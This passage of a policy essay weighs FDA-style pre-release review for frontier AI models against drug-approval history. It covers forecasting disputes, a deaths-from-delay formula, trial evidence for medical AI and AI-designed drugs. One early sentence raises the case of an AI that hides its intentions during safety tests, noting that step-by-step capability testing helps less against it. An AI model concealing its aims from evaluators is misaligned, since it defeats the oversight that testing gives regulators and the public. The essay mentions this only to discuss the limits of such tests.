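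For this reason Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", in which people, perhaps with the help of AI, would describe harms that have not happened yet, as military planners do in war games and some novelists do in fiction. He wants to avoid the "Lucretius problem", the writer Nassim Taleb's name for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. He notes that pharmacology also began with description, because scientists had to describe poisoning before they could count it.

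His position gives officials no formula. They should treat an imagined disaster as a reason to investigate, for example by testing whether a model can do what the scenario requires. The results could then justify a rule. This seems right for dangers that testers can approach in steps, such as a model's ability to find software flaws, but it helps less with an AI that hides its intentions during the tests.

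### Disputed probabilities

Many opponents of AI rules accept that extinction would be far worse than thalidomide but think it is too unlikely to affect policy. In Hyperdimensional's *Let's Talk About AI X-Risk*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball calls such a scenario "highly unlikely", though he does not say that the eminent people who predict catastrophe are flatly wrong. He complains that the debate relies on thought experiments and overextended metaphors, and asks, for example, whether the superhuman persuasion that worried writers attribute to future AI really exists.

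*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* makes a more general objection. It argues that forecasts of up to five years may be reasonable, but the accuracy of longer forecasts is so hard to judge that governments can hardly use them. Actuaries start from the base rate, meaning how often something has happened before, and the base rate for human extinction is zero.

The base rate of human extinction is weak evidence, because it has to be zero for anyone to be alive to calculate it. Relying on it is also the mistake that Carpenter calls the Lucretius problem. The doubt about long-range forecasts is more serious, but it applies equally to forecasts of the lives that AI will save, including those that opponents of regulation use.

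Tyler Cowen, the economist who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, started a dispute about what such uncertainty implies. Commenters on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* took him to mean that if nobody can know the risk, people should worry less about it. Alexander called this argument the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" in his own reply. One commenter argued that people who know very little about the danger should move toward the middle, with optimists becoming more worried and pessimists less.

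The commenters are right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. And because one chance in 80,000 is such a low threshold, someone who is unsure will probably put the risk well above it. But the threshold applies to how much a review would reduce the risk, and someone unsure about the danger should be just as unsure whether 30 days of tests would reduce it. Uncertainty about AI supports looking for better tests more clearly than it supports making tests compulsory.

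One reader raised another problem with the probabilities in Alexander's argument, suggesting that people who campaigned against nuclear power would have given odds of disaster much like those he gives for AI. If so, a strong fear of catastrophe is poor evidence that one will happen, even when intelligent people share the fear. To answer this, Alexander would have to rely on his reasons for thinking that AI fails differently, which he had hoped not to need.

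### Contagious drugs and ordinary AI

Some medicines can also harm people who never took them. Blood products and other medicines made from living material can carry an infection, and one contaminated batch can infect many patients, who may then infect other people. These harms are correlated, people infected outside the hospital did not consent to the risk, and withdrawing the product doesn't stop the spread. Of the four differences between drug harms and AI harms, only the size of the worst case clearly remains.

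Drug regulators have dealt with products whose harms can spread without abandoning approval. Carpenter thinks this is possible because specialists in infectious disease know many of the warning signs. If he is right, the main obstacle to reviewing AI is that nobody knows its warning signs yet, and it matters less that its harms could spread.

Most AI products could do only limited damage. A program that reads X-rays can miss a tumour, and a chatbot can tell a patient with a heart attack to wait until morning. A single fault may affect every hospital that uses the program, so these harms are more correlated than one doctor's mistakes. But hospitals can check the program's answers against what later happened to patients, and they can stop using it. For these products the comparison with beta-blockers is fair, and a long delay could cause deaths while preventing nothing worse than ordinary errors.

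Alexander agrees. He writes that he and Aaronson do not really disagree, because Aaronson was mostly arguing against people who would ban AI for spreading misinformation, while Alexander was defending caution about AI that could destroy the world. His exception for AI therefore applies to very few products.

Congress might not keep the exception that narrow. People who fear new technology may not care much about the difference between extinction and misinformation, and a campaign against one risk can produce a law about another. The thalidomide scandal, which was about safety, led to a rule requiring proof of efficacy. An AI law passed after a catastrophe could likewise burden the X-ray program along with the frontier models. A law limited to models with specific, measurable abilities, as the June 2026 order is, would reduce this danger. Security incidents such as the break-in at Hugging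 Face fall between the two groups, since frontier models cause them but officials can count them.

### Delay and defence

A delay can also increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Alexander's ten technologies are independent, so surviving the first does not help with the second. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises a similar model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, some of which could destroy civilisation. The essay objects that if the draws are independent, no invention can protect people from a later one. In reality, inventions often do. Better vaccines make a new virus less dangerous, and an AI model that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them.

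A delay in drug approval during COVID could have killed many people at once. A large trial showed that dexamethasone, which doctors already prescribed for other conditions, helped some COVID patients, and physicians began using it within hours. Tabarrok thinks a million people would probably have died if the drug had needed new FDA trials for that use. In a pandemic, one late decision can harm millions of people, so the harms of wrongful delay can be as correlated as those of wrongful approval. An AI rule that held up defensive tools during a wave of computer attacks would also cause correlated harm.

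Delay can also reduce the time for safety research. A commenter on *Slowing down AI progress* argues that researchers learn more about controlling advanced AI as they get closer to building it. If the United States and Britain slow their companies, those companies will have less time to do this work before a rival catches up. The argument assumes that the companies would use their lead for safety research, and nothing obliges them to. It also assumes that rivals would not slow down too, so it applies more to a national rule than to an international agreement.

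How much these objections matter depends on who has to wait. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, its selected partners had the model before most attackers did, so the delay probably made the public safer even though the model did not change. The June 2026 order follows the same plan. This approach can work against people who misuse a model to attack computers, but it offers much less protection if the danger comes from the model itself, because the partners would be the first people exposed.

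## How certain the benefits of earlier AI release are

Supporters of AI rules also question how much patients would lose if a model came out later. When critics of the FDA estimated deaths from a delay, the drug had usually been on sale abroad, and researchers had compared it with a placebo or an older treatment. Critics disagreed widely about when the delay to beta-blockers began, but much less about the yearly benefit, because large trials had measured it. Nobody has run such a comparison on an unreleased AI model, so the benefit that a review would delay is a forecast.

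### The drug formula applied to AI

Most drug tolls multiply the lives a drug saves each year by the length of the delay. For AI the calculation needs two more factors:

deaths from delay = lives saved per year × years of delay × share owed to the new model × probability that the forecast is right

The estimate of lives saved per year should reflect how many people would use the model, and count only the benefit they could not have had from models already available. A hospital waiting for a new model can keep using the old one, much as a patient waiting for a new blood-pressure drug could take an older one. This simple calculation assumes that if the forecast is wrong, the model saves nobody. If the model would also have killed patients, the calculation should subtract those deaths, because the delay prevented them.

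The highest annual figure for beta-blockers is 17,000 lives, which Walter Williams attributes to the FDA. At that rate, and with both new factors set at 100 per cent, a 30-day wait gives

17,000 × 30/365 ≈ 1,400 deaths

A rate of 17,000 deaths a year gives 119,000 deaths over seven years, the estimate that one account attributes to Louis Lasagna. The FDA's range of 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, from the 1981 newspaper report, would give about 530 to 820 deaths over 30 days.

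| Lives saved per year | Delay | Share owed to the new model | Probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 7 years | 100% | 100% | 119,000 |
| 17,000 | 30 days | 100% | 100% | 1,400 |
| 17,000 | 30 days | 50% | 50% | 350 |
| 17,000 | 30 days | 10% | 10% | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 days | 50% | 50% | 20,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 year | 50% | 50% | 250,000 |

The million lives a year and the percentages are illustrative. No measurements limit these numbers, so someone can get almost any death toll by choosing the inputs.

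Opponents of review mostly dispute the delay and the yearly benefit, because they expect a 30-day review to grow longer and think a general-purpose model would do far more good than any one drug. Supporters mostly dispute the share and the probability.

The share of a new model's benefits that people lose during a delay depends on how AI improves. If each model is only slightly better than the last, people lose little by waiting a month. If a new model can do something that no earlier model could, as Mythos apparently did with software flaws, the share could be close to 100 per cent. Chilson's point that models are replaced after 10 to 15 months supports his side, because customers would be unlikely to switch so quickly if the new models were not much better.

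Drug trials offer a rough starting point for estimating the probability that an unreleased model will save lives. Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that only about 10 per cent of the drugs that enter human trials succeed, although all of them had looked promising in the laboratory and in animals. A claim that an unreleased model will save lives in a particular way has no better support than that, so 10 per cent is a fair first guess for any single claim. The probability that the model will save lives in at least one way is higher, because a general-purpose model has many uses.

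### What trials of medical AI have measured

AI is already widely used in hospitals, but there is little trial evidence on how many lives it saves. By 5 December 2025 the FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of all these devices and found registered trials for 34. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. Another 28 measured accuracy or some other stand-in for health, and three measured outcomes such as how smoothly a department ran. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, and only three of those had a registered trial.

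This is in large part because most AI devices reach the market through a legal route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may never have had a good trial either.

The search would have missed unregistered studies and any that companies kept private, and without a comparison group of ordinary devices, it can't show whether AI is unusual in this respect. But an earlier paper, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, similarly found randomised trials reported for six of the 691 devices it covered, which were cleared up to 2023.

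Because there have been few trials of the devices, the number of authorised devices, which Townhall uses to show what a slowdown would put at risk, is very weak evidence of how many lives they save. The shortage of trials doesn't show that the devices are useless.

There is one good trial, of a program that read patients' electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned the doctor when it predicted a high risk of death. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes the trial, which randomised 15,965 hospital patients under the care of 39 physicians. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients had died in the group with warnings and 4.3 per cent in the group without, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients the program had marked as high-risk, whose risk of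 death fell by 31 per cent (plausible range 10 to 47 per cent).

The estimates of deaths from the beta-blocker delay relied on this kind of evidence, which makes the formula usable. If hospitals used the program for a million such patients a year and got the same result, it would save about 7,000 lives annually, and a 30-day delay would lead to about 575 deaths. The share and the probability in the formula need little discounting, because the trial compared the program with ordinary care.

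Other favourable evidence is weaker. *From assistance to autonomy* cites a rapid review of 13 studies of AI in heart care, with 22,641 participants, in which 85 per cent of the studies reported better outcomes. Six of the 13 were observational, and the share of favourable studies is a poor guide if researchers seldom publish unfavourable ones. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* reports that AI-assisted reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening found 17.6 per cent more cancers without calling back more women. Researchers are still following patients to learn whether fewer die. The number of deaths prevented is probably smaller than the number of extra cancers found, because doctors would have found and cured some of those cancers later, and others would never have become dangerous.

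Some medical AI has performed much worse than its buyers expected. More than half of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to give early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an outside test in which it missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. An estimate of the deaths caused by delaying the program would have been too high if it had assumed the benefit buyers hoped for.

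### Medical tools and frontier models

The program that read electrocardiograms does one job, and the FDA regulates such tools as medical devices. The June 2026 order does not affect them because it covers models that are good at attacking computers. Current AI rules are therefore least likely to delay the benefits with the best evidence.

In the same systematic review, the closest thing to a trial of a frontier model's medical value is a study of 50 doctors. Some could consult a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as well as their usual sources, and the others had only those sources. They worked through 244 written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without, and the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely. The study involved no patients, and newer models may help doctors more, but its results do not support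 a forecast of thousands of lives saved.

Forecasts of money saved are easier to find than forecasts of lives saved. Townhall cites a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research that estimates broader use of AI in American health care would save roughly $200 billion to $360 billion a year. A 30-day delay that postponed all of these savings would cost $16 billion to $30 billion. But the estimate covers AI in general, and Townhall itself writes that most medical AI so far has handled paperwork and administration. Hospitals could get much of the savings from models they already have. If a new frontier model accounted for a tenth of the savings, the delay would still cost $1.6 billion to $3 billion.

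The boundary between the two kinds of AI is becoming less clear as companies build medical products on general-purpose models. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that the FDA has published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (AI that produces text or images) and asked for comments by 19 October 2026. Such a product could be held up by a delay to the underlying model and then by its own FDA review. It might also avoid that review, because the government is allowing some Medicare pilot projects without it, according to Townhall.

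### Medicines designed with AI

Opponents of AI rules often cite new medicines, which could save far more lives than better paperwork. As of October 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

The candidate nearest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease plaque psoriasis. Takeda, its maker, announced good results from the final phase of trials in *Zasocitinib's Promising Phase 3 Psoriasis Results*. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists an expected FDA decision in early 2027, but notes a dispute over whether AI discovered the drug, because its discovery combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Patients would welcome approval, but it would save few lives, since psoriasis rarely kills.

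Rentosertib has a stronger claim to be called an AI-discovered drug, since Insilico Medicine used generative AI both to pick its target and to design the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease that gradually scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose described and fell by 20.3 millilitres on a placebo. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that a phase 3 trial has begun, with a target of 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres over 52 weeks. Its main measure is again the loss of lung capacity, so even a clear success would leave the number of lives saved uncertain.

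Other candidates have failed, including Verge Genomics' drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, which did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Bilodeau adds that AI drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1 but may lose that advantage later. However, PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that small companies built around AI move 45 per cent of their drugs on from phase 2, against 29 per cent across the industry. If that lasted, about 50 per cent more drugs would advance from the same number of phase 2 trials, but the figure comes from limited data.

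AI agents have also shown some skill at choosing which treatments to develop. Stanford researchers had them catalogue about 50,000 past trials, which took less than a week, and then propose a treatment for lung cancer. Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?* reports that the agents used only information from before January 2025, and that a drug company independently came up with the same broad approach that August. This is encouraging, but the agents' lead was in proposing a treatment, and the researchers stress that such findings still need laboratory work and human trials.

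### The drug-approval bottleneck

A medicine found by AI has to pass the same trials as any other. In the 2025 Marginal Revolution post "AI and the FDA", Alex Tabarrok quotes Dean Ball's forecast that companies will announce batches of promising new drugs toward the end of the decade, while the FDA's backlog reaches a record and "no American will feel those benefits". Tabarrok agrees that AI will strain the agency. If they are right, the drug lag could hold back AI's health benefits more than any AI rule now in force.

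Anthropic has claimed that one of its models could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. A tenfold gain over the whole process would cut the usual 10 to 15 years to little more than a year. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs, explain that this will not happen because AI speeds up the search for a molecule but does little to shorten the trials. Suppose that a drug takes 12 years, with four spent finding and preparing it and eight on trials and review. Making the first part ten times faster reduces the total to 8.4 years.

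Anthropic then withdrew the model for a time during its dispute with the government, which is the kind of delay critics fear. A laboratory that relied on the model would have fallen behind by at most the weeks it was unavailable, and any drug the laboratory was designing would still have had years of trials ahead.

Those lost weeks may or may not delay patients' access to new drugs. If each drug goes through trials at its own pace, one discovered a month later reaches patients a month later. If drugs instead queue for too few trial sites, patients and investors, one discovered a month earlier just waits a month longer. Ball's forecast of a backlog implies a queue, in which case an AI rule that delayed discovery by 30 days would do patients little harm until someone sped up the trials.

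Better drugs would not necessarily make trials quicker. Ruxandra Teslo, who works on reforming clinical trials, made this point in response to Dario Amodei's prediction that trials of AI-designed drugs might take one year. She distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its length, using the example of osteoporosis. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone in much the same way as older women with the disease, so tests on them predict very well which drugs will work. As a result, 83.7 per cent of phase 3 trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development, because broken bones are infrequent and a trial must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. If AI could predict equally well for every disease which drugs will work, the slow trials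 would remain, and companies would favour diseases such as cancer, where results come sooner.

Companies are also trying to predict trial results by computer. According to *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story published by KSL, the Danish start-up BioinvestGPT has correctly predicted the outcome of five out of six prominent trials. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 11 per cent of the time, so six trials are too few to prove much. Even a reliable predictor would mostly help companies drop bad drugs early, unless regulators accepted its predictions as proof.

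Tabarrok would like regulators to rely less on large trials. He argues that a mechanic who knows what is wrong with a car fixes it without running an experiment, and that medicine should become more like that as knowledge of the body grows. Epstein and Niazi accept this where the biology is already well understood. A near copy of an existing biological medicine may not need a new trial to show that it works, because laboratory tests can compare it with the original in great detail. But they would insist on a trial for a first drug against an unproven cause of Alzheimer's disease, even if an algorithm gave it a very high chance of success. Their position is more convincing for now, because about nine in ten drugs that scientists had reason to believe in still fail when tested in people.

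The FDA can decide on an application quickly. BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026) reports that the agency approved daraxonrasib, a cancer drug, 40 days after the company applied. By 9 October the FDA had approved 46 new drugs in 2026, as many as in all of 2025, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). Reforms to the trials that come before the application could save more time than AI developers would gain by avoiding a 30-day review. Bunin (2026), in *Drug Discovery Industry Roundup with Barry Bunin*, relays officials' claim that a new pilot programme could shorten early trials by 6 to 12 months. Teslo points to Australia, where an ethics committee can approve most early trials and the regulator only has to be notified. Industry leaders told her that sites there start giving patients the drug about twice as fast as in the United States.

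Doctors can already prescribe approved drugs for new uses without waiting for new trials or approval, and Tabarrok thinks AI's nearest benefit is finding such uses among thousands of existing medicines. Delaying a frontier model could affect patients quickly through this route. But his example, dexamethasone for COVID, was backed by a large trial. Doctors would give an AI model's suggestion less weight, and they were slow to adopt beta-blockers even after large trials.

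### Why uncertain benefits still count

An uncertain benefit can still be worth a great deal. A 10 per cent chance of saving 170,000 lives a year is worth as much, on average, as saving 17,000 for certain. A general-purpose model also has many chances to succeed. If it had 20 medical uses, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of saving lives, the chance that at least one worked would be 88 per cent. The critics are right that a fair estimate should add up all the uses, including those outside medicine. Out of Control does this in principle when it counts productivity gains and safer hospitals among the benefits a review could postpone. The estimate should then include harmful uses too, because a general-purpose model can also be misused in many ways.

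The benefits of a drug can also be uncertain before approval. In August 1977, the practolol trial was almost the only evidence an FDA official had that propranolol would save heart-attack survivors. If she had put the chance at one in two, waiting until November 1981 would still have led to 14,000 to 21,500 expected deaths, assuming every suitable patient would have taken the drug. Ignoring the benefit because it was unproven would have been a serious mistake. However, her estimate would have been based on a large randomised trial, and no such trial supports forecasts of the next frontier model's benefits.

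The critics' best point is that a 30-day test of whether a model can break into computers, unlike a drug trial, doesn't measure whether it helps patients, so the benefit is as uncertain after the test as before it. That uncertainty reduces the expected loss from a delay, but only the danger being tested for can justify the delay.

Abulibdeh and colleagues suggest a way to gather some of the evidence on benefits without a long wait before release. They want medical device companies to run modest studies around the time of clearance, then trials of at least 2,000 patients in several hospitals once the product is on sale. Researchers could study frontier models similarly, by measuring what happens to patients when hospitals switch from one model to the next, and use the result to estimate how a month's delay to the next release would affect patients.
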